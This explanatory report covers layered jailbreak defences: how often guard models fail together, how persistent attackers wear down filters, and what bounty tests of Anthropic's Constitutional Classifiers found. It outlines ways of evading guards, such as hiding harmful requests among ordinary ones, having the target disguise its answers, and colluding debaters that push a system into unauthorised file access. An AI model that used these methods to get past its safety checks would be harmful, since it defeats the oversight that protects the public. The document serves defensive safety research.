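|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 7.8% |

The second guard stops another 21% of harmful answers and the fourth only another 1.9%, but each adds about the same number of false alarms. Because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, the later guards may not be worth having even when their errors are independent.

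If two guards must agree before the system blocks an answer, it blocks a harmless answer only when both guards wrongly flag it, and misses a harmful one when either guard fails to flag it. The pair blocks only 0.04% of harmless answers but misses 51% of harmful ones.

### What happened when researchers combined guards

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compares 19 attacks and 15 defences under fixed query budgets, which limit how many prompts an attack may send for each goal. It reports success rates for a single query and for the whole budget, which are similar to the rates per attempt and per goal.

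Four of the defences were guards that check the answer. The paper abbreviates them as LG, WG, XG and GR. The first two appear to be Llama Guard and WildGuard. This table shows the share of goals that five representative attacks reached within their budgets, averaged over two target models. "Adaptive" is the name of an attack.

| Guard | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal | SeqBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
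| None | 100% | 93.5% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| LG | 5% | 15% | 3.5% | 97% | 40% |
| WG | 18% | 17% | 7.5% | 62.5% | 36.5% |
| GR | 9% | 15.5% | 5% | 91.5% | 38.5% |
| XG | 71% | 86.5% | 53% | 100% | 93.5% |

Three of the guards work well against three of the attacks but poorly against SeqBreak, which hides a harmful request in a series of ordinary ones. The harmful part of the answer may be too small a share of the text for a guard to detect.

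SeqBreak also shows why the number of queries allowed matters. LG lowered the attack's success on a single query from 69% to 55%, and WG lowered it to 23%. With more queries, the attack still reached 97% of its goals against LG and 62.5% against WG.

#### Do the misses overlap?

On average, LG cut attack success within the budget by 67.0% and WG cut it by 70.8%. Together they cut it by 83.7%. A third guard raised the reduction to 86.7% and a fourth to 87.6%.

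If the guards' misses were independent, the first two together would cut attack success by about 90% (0.330 × 0.292 leaves about 10%), and three would cut it by 97%. The real combinations did much worse, so the guards must miss many of the same attacks.

These percentages are averages over very different attacks, so the calculation is only illustrative. Multiplying the guards' results for each attack and target model, then averaging the products, gives a closer estimate. The comparison assumes that Luo and Han averaged the combinations over the same attacks.

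| Guards | Expected cut, from the averages | Expected cut, attack by attack | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG and WG | 90.4% | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| LG, WG and GR | 96.8% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| All four | 97.3% | 87.4% | 87.6% |

The shortfall almost disappears when the calculation is done attack by attack. The guards fell short of 97% mainly because they are all weak against the same kind of attack. With three guards, SeqBreak accounts for nearly nine tenths of the attack success that this calculation predicts. Adding a guard that could stop SeqBreak would therefore help much more than adding another like the first three. The fourth guard could not have helped much anyway, since by itself it cut attack success by only 16%.

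Despite the close match, the guards probably also miss many of the same answers within each type of attack. To beat two guards, an attacker needs one answer that gets past both. Suppose each guard independently misses 20% of harmful answers, and the attacker obtains five. The attacker beats either guard alone 67% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives 45%. But each answer has only a 4% chance of passing both guards, so the attacker would beat the pair 18% of the time. If the guards' misses were independent for every answer, the combinations should therefore have done better than the attack-by-attack figures, but they did not.

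#### Combining checks at different stages

Luo and Han also combined defences that act at different stages, such as a check on the prompt and a check on the answer. They tested these combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. False alarm rates ranged from 1.2% to 8.0%, a large difference when most requests are harmless.

Checking both the prompt and the answer can still add little protection if the same model does both. In Chang, Chu and colleagues' test on successful jailbreaks, Llama Guard 4 missed 41% of the prompts, then caught only 14% of the answers to those missed prompts. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 3% of the answers to the prompts it had missed.

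### Measuring the overlap

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives an exact formula for two defences that face the same inputs. If an attack gets past the first with probability p₁ and past the second with probability p₂, it gets past both with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. When ρ is zero, only the product remains, as in the rule for independent errors. A positive ρ means that the defences tend to fail together.

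The averages for LG and WG give a product of 0.096 and a square-root term of 0.214. The pair actually left 0.163 of the original success, so ρ is about 0.31. This value is again only illustrative, because a proper calculation needs the results for each input.

Even a guard that is strongly correlated with the first is useful if it catches something the first one missed. In the CASCADE averages, WG cut attack success by 71% alone, but by only 51% when the attack had to pass LG first. The third guard removed 18% of what remained, and the fourth 7%.

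The correlation can reach 1 only if both defences fail equally often, so its values are not directly comparable across pairs with different failure rates. For LG and WG, the highest possible value is about 0.91. A developer could divide the measured value by this maximum, or report the share of the first guard's misses that the second one catches.

High agreement between guards can be weak evidence that they miss the same harmful answers. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 agreed on 93% of 200 answers to harmful requests. But they were used to check whether the target model had refused, which is often obvious, and two guards can agree on every easy case while missing different hard ones. To measure how much their misses overlap, researchers need human-labelled harmful answers and a record of which guards missed each one. They should also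 report results for each type of attack, since a shared weakness to one type can account for most of the overlap.

The same formula applies to false alarms. When guards block the same harmless answers, the combination blocks fewer harmless answers in total than the rule for independent errors predicts, so overlap reduces false alarms even though it weakens protection.

### Do models from different developers fail on different prompts?

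Different models make some different mistakes, but they share more errors than their different names suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice exams. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

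One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Using models from different developers therefore does not guarantee that their errors will be independent.

Studies of jailbreaks support the evidence from exam mistakes, although an exam mistake is not the same as a missed attack. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that models that represent text more similarly tend to fail on the same jailbreaks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) studied 82 models from 24 providers and found that a defence that worked on one model transferred better to another when the two behaved similarly than when they came from the same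 provider. Measured behaviour is therefore a better guide to the diversity of a group of models than which companies developed them.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, looked for the source of the differences. They started with 75 small models, three pre-trained separately on each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, and correlated the results.

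| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Two models adapted from the same pre-trained model have almost identical weaknesses. A separate training run on the same data makes more difference than a change of data. This suggests that developers should avoid a reviewer built on the target's base model, even if their later training differed. The result may not carry over to large guard models, because the tested models had at most a billion parameters and the researchers tested refusals, not the ability to review answers.

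A correlation of 0.78 is still high, and the strongest prompts transferred especially well. Chang, Kuo and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. A model from a separate run failed on them 93% as often as the first model, and one that also had different data failed 92% as often. The best attack template was less consistent, staying the best in only 27% of pairs of models from separate runs, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run.

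Models can also differ because one is weaker. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that prompt injections that succeeded on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, also succeeded on other models 82.5% of the time, compared with 39.1% for those that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1. Part of this difference would appear even without shared weaknesses, because the other models fail more often than GPT-5. Still, the result suggests that a weaker model will rarely catch an attack that fools a stronger one, whichever company made the weaker model.

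The most direct test of mixed reviewers found a small benefit. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes harm detectors that read a language model's internal signals. The best single detector had an F1 score of 86.7%, and the best combination, which used two Qwen models and a Llama model, reached 87.7%. Combinations of Qwen and Llama tended to beat pairs from the same family.

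## Do the gains last when an attacker keeps trying?

A persistent attacker can undo much of a defence's gain. The earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, where p is the chance of success per attempt. If a defence cuts p from 10% to 1%, the attacker's chance over 50 attempts falls from 99.5% to 39.5%, but over 500 attempts it is back up to 99.3%. Keeping it below 1% over 1,000 attempts would require a p of about 0.001%. Few defences fail that rarely, so protection against a persistent attacker usually also depends on limiting the number of attempts.

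### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard to reach, but some are much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks exponentially with more attempts on any single problem, but often shrinks much more slowly when averaged across many problems. The average falls more slowly because the hardest problems make up more and more of the remaining failures.

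Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecast. They assume that the chance of success varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large n, the share of goals reached at least once is then about

1 − C × n^(−α)

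where C depends on α and β. Success rises faster when α is larger, which means that fewer goals are almost impossible to reach. The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of their simulations. The average success rate per attempt is 9.1% in both columns.

| Attempts per goal | All goals equally hard | Goals differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 50 | 99% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% |

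When goals vary in difficulty, the attacker succeeds more slowly than the simple formula predicts. But with ten times as many attempts, the attacker still achieves about 60% of the goals that remained.

Short tests can also make a model look safer than it is. If 100 attempts at a goal all fail, a common forecasting method treats that goal as unreachable. Feng and colleagues compared forecasts with results after 1,000 attempts at each of 159 goals, using three automated attacks on two models. The common method's forecasts were off by 12 percentage points on average and were never too high. Their own method was off by 1.7 points.

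The best attack in a short test may not be the best in a long one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered letters did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial text. It overtook the trained model by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained model. With a second judge, the figures were 89% and 72%, so the order was the same, although 1,000 attempts give any judge many chances to make a mistake.

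Attackers also learn from failed prompts what the defence blocks, and they can reuse successful ones. Their most valuable discovery is a universal jailbreak, a method that works for most harmful requests in a particular field. When someone finds one, the success rate may jump from almost zero to almost 100% until the developer fixes the weakness, and an average success rate doesn't show this jump.

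### How bans limit the number of attempts

A developer that runs its own model can ban attackers. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then makes about five attempts per account and has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before the ban. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 39%, about the same as for 50 attempts without bans. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are hard to get.

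*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that combines bans with identity checks. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities.

The developer waits for repeated requests because filters also flag honest users. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 2,000, a person who sends 2,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

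Bans have no effect on someone who runs a model with public weights on their own computer. They can also punish the wrong person after a prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has paid people to spend thousands of hours attacking its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are trained on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and allow.

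*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which one model checked the prompt and another checked the answer as the target wrote it. The system increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that could beat this arrangement. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking material, so the prompt checker missed it. Others made the target disguise its answer, and sometimes the answer made sense only with the prompt, which the answer checker never received.

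These tricks also made the target less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32% and 49% under two such attacks. A successful attacker may therefore get worse help than an undefended model would give, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that better ones could preserve more of the model's ability.

#### The three successors

Anthropic then built and tested three new arrangements:

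- **Exchange classifier:** one model reads the prompt and then checks the answer alongside it as the target writes.
- **Two-stage classifier:** a small model checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a larger one.
- **Production system:** a linear probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the target model computes internally as it writes. Because the target computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers trained the probe on its average score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not block an answer. They also gave more weight in training to the parts of each exchange where the probe's harm score was highest, which kept it from learning to treat the harmless opening of a harmful answer as suspicious.

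When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In a static test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than two classifiers did. The probe's scores also correlated less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits the earlier finding that a second guard helps most when it makes different mistakes. Here the difference came from examining the target's internal state rather than from using another company's model. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

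#### What the paid attackers found

Anthropic gave its red-teamers eight questions about weapons and offered up to $25,000, later $35,000, for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. Other models scored the answers, and a successful answer had to contain at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

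| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

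The saving in computation is the clearest gain. If the rebuilt first version had the 23% overhead reported in 2025, the production system would add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the target model.

The gain in protection is less certain. At the first version's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but by chance alone they would have found one or none more than a tenth of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the bounties and half the questions between tests. Some of those changes helped the attackers, which makes the later results more impressive.

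The production system refused about 0.05% of requests when Anthropic tried it on a month of real traffic. The false-alarm rate is at most that, and lower if some of the refused requests were harmful. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the earlier system refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new designs. The classifiers cover only one group of weapons. A filter for fraud or hacking would probably cause more false alarms, because harmful and ordinary requests look more alike in those areas.

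The tests also suggest that monitoring could catch persistent attackers. Anthropic counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of them refused. That threshold is at least 68 times the refusal rate in ordinary traffic for each of the four systems. In 200 queries, a person above the threshold would expect at least ten refusals, while an ordinary user would expect at most 0.15. More careful attackers might keep their refusal rate below 5%, so this count would miss them.

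#### Hours as a measure of protection

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort, because a program can send thousands in a day. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also recorded how long people took to develop successful attacks. Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions against the first version, and took an average of 27 hours each to develop, by the attackers' own estimates. One jailbreak did so against the exchange classifier, and took 100 hours.

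No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got answers to all eight questions past the two-stage classifier. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort, so a bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence that no such attack exists.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its discoverer 30 hours, and no attack that got all eight questions answered. The total is a better guide to the average time per discovery because it includes the hours of people who found nothing, while the 30 hours better indicate how quickly a skilled or lucky person can find a vulnerability.

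Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours also does not rule out a fairly high rate of discovery. If similar attackers found one every 580 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours.

### How good are filters in late 2026?

Researchers who adapt their attacks to a defence have usually beaten it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that beat 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a 71% success rate against a layered pipeline that had stopped every earlier attack.

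These results are compatible with Anthropic's. An attack that takes an expert weeks to develop can have a high success rate once finished, but the defence it beats may still discourage most people.

Weaknesses in misuse filters have also delayed releases at Anthropic. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, though its existing models remain available. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in an essay published on 30 November 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

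Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 were as robust as before. Both statements can be true, because a stronger model needs a better filter. If the filter misses the same share of harmful answers, each missed answer can do more damage.

### Has anyone tested debate this way?

No published study appears to have tested whether a debate designed as a defence keeps refusing harmful requests when the attacker knows about the debate and adapts to it. Qi and colleagues rewrote requests for debates, but they attacked frameworks built for solving problems. *RedDebate* relied mainly on standard benchmarks, and its researchers didn't test whether an attacker could corrupt the stored lessons. They argue that this would be difficult because the system saves a lesson only after a debate and a check by Llama Guard. But Llama Guard makes mistakes, and a persistent attacker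 could look for them.

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this in MADBench, but they used a fixed set of jailbreaks. The 12% reduction they found in harmful replies also rests on very few cases. Jailbreaks succeeded 2.38% of the time against debate, which implies about 2.7% against a single model. Those rates match one harmful reply in 42 for debate and one in 37 for the single model, or two in 84 and two in 74, so both may have produced the same number of harmful replies.

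The same researchers did design some attacks around debate, but these aimed to cause wrong answers, higher costs or unauthorised actions. When they corrupted the model that assigns the work and writes the final answer, the attack succeeded every time, so the debate gave no protection against it.

Longer discussion didn't help much against corrupted debaters either. When three of the five colluded, 28% of previously correct answers became wrong after one round of debate, 27% after two and 33% after three. When the three tried to make the system read a file without permission, it took an unauthorised action in every task. But it also did so in 49% of tasks when the attackers wanted only a wrong answer, so the attack wasn't responsible for all of these failures.

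#### What persistence would do to debate's gains

In *RedDebate*, the best debate format without stored lessons lowered the rate of harmful answers by up to 46%. If a debate lowered an attacker's success per attempt by the same amount, and success was already rare, the attacker could restore the original odds by making 1.85 times as many attempts. The developer would have to generate nine debate answers for every request, including the harmless ones. This is a poor trade unless the debate also makes attackers easier to catch.

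Debate between models might help against an attacker who keeps trying. If one debater refuses and the others comply, the developer could treat the disagreement as a warning and count it towards banning the user. Attackers who see only the final answer would also find it harder to work out which debater they had failed to persuade. But a single reviewing model can flag attacks with less computation, and nobody has shown that disagreement in a debate identifies attackers more reliably.

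A debate could also fail in the same way as a single model, because a method that persuades most of the debaters would keep working until the developer noticed it. The lessons in *RedDebate* might shorten that period, since they lowered error rates on unfamiliar prompts. But those prompts came from other benchmarks and weren't written to get around the lessons.

### Is slowing an attacker enough?

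Clymer and colleagues argue that a defence can reduce risk to an acceptable level even if people sometimes beat it. They estimate the risk as

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

where an attempt means a serious effort to cause large-scale harm over more than two weeks. The chance of success depends on how much time a person is willing to spend. Safeguards add the time needed to get around them, so some people give up before they succeed.

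To measure the added time, the developer would have red-teamers work through a set of harmful requests and record how long each one takes. Bans would disrupt the test, so instead of banning anyone, the developer would add the time a separate team needs to get past the identity checks.

For example, suppose a project takes 100 hours with an undefended model, and the time people are willing to spend is spread evenly between 0 and 400 hours. Then 75% of them would finish. A defence that adds 30 hours lowers this to 67.5%, and one that adds 300 hours stops everyone. The same 30 hours would matter much more if few people were willing to spend over 130 hours.

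The case for relying on delay also depends on how quickly the developer reacts. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing suddenly while many people were partway through harmful projects. With settings invented for illustration, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would act in time. The researchers warn that real estimates would be very uncertain.

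Delay may not be enough. One skilled person can spend 30 hours finding a jailbreak and then publish it, so everyone else can use it almost immediately. Attackers can also leave a program running while they do something else, so the extra hours may not discourage them. Clymer and colleagues' model covers novices with less than $30,000, but a well-funded group could hire experts, buy accounts and wait.

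Some harms also happen too fast for a patch to help. Someone building a weapon may need a model's help for months, which gives the model's developer time to notice. A prompt injection can send out private data in a single step, and banning an account afterwards doesn't get the data back. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. Against them, a defence has to prevent the first success, and slightly lowering the chance that each attempt succeeds gives little protection.
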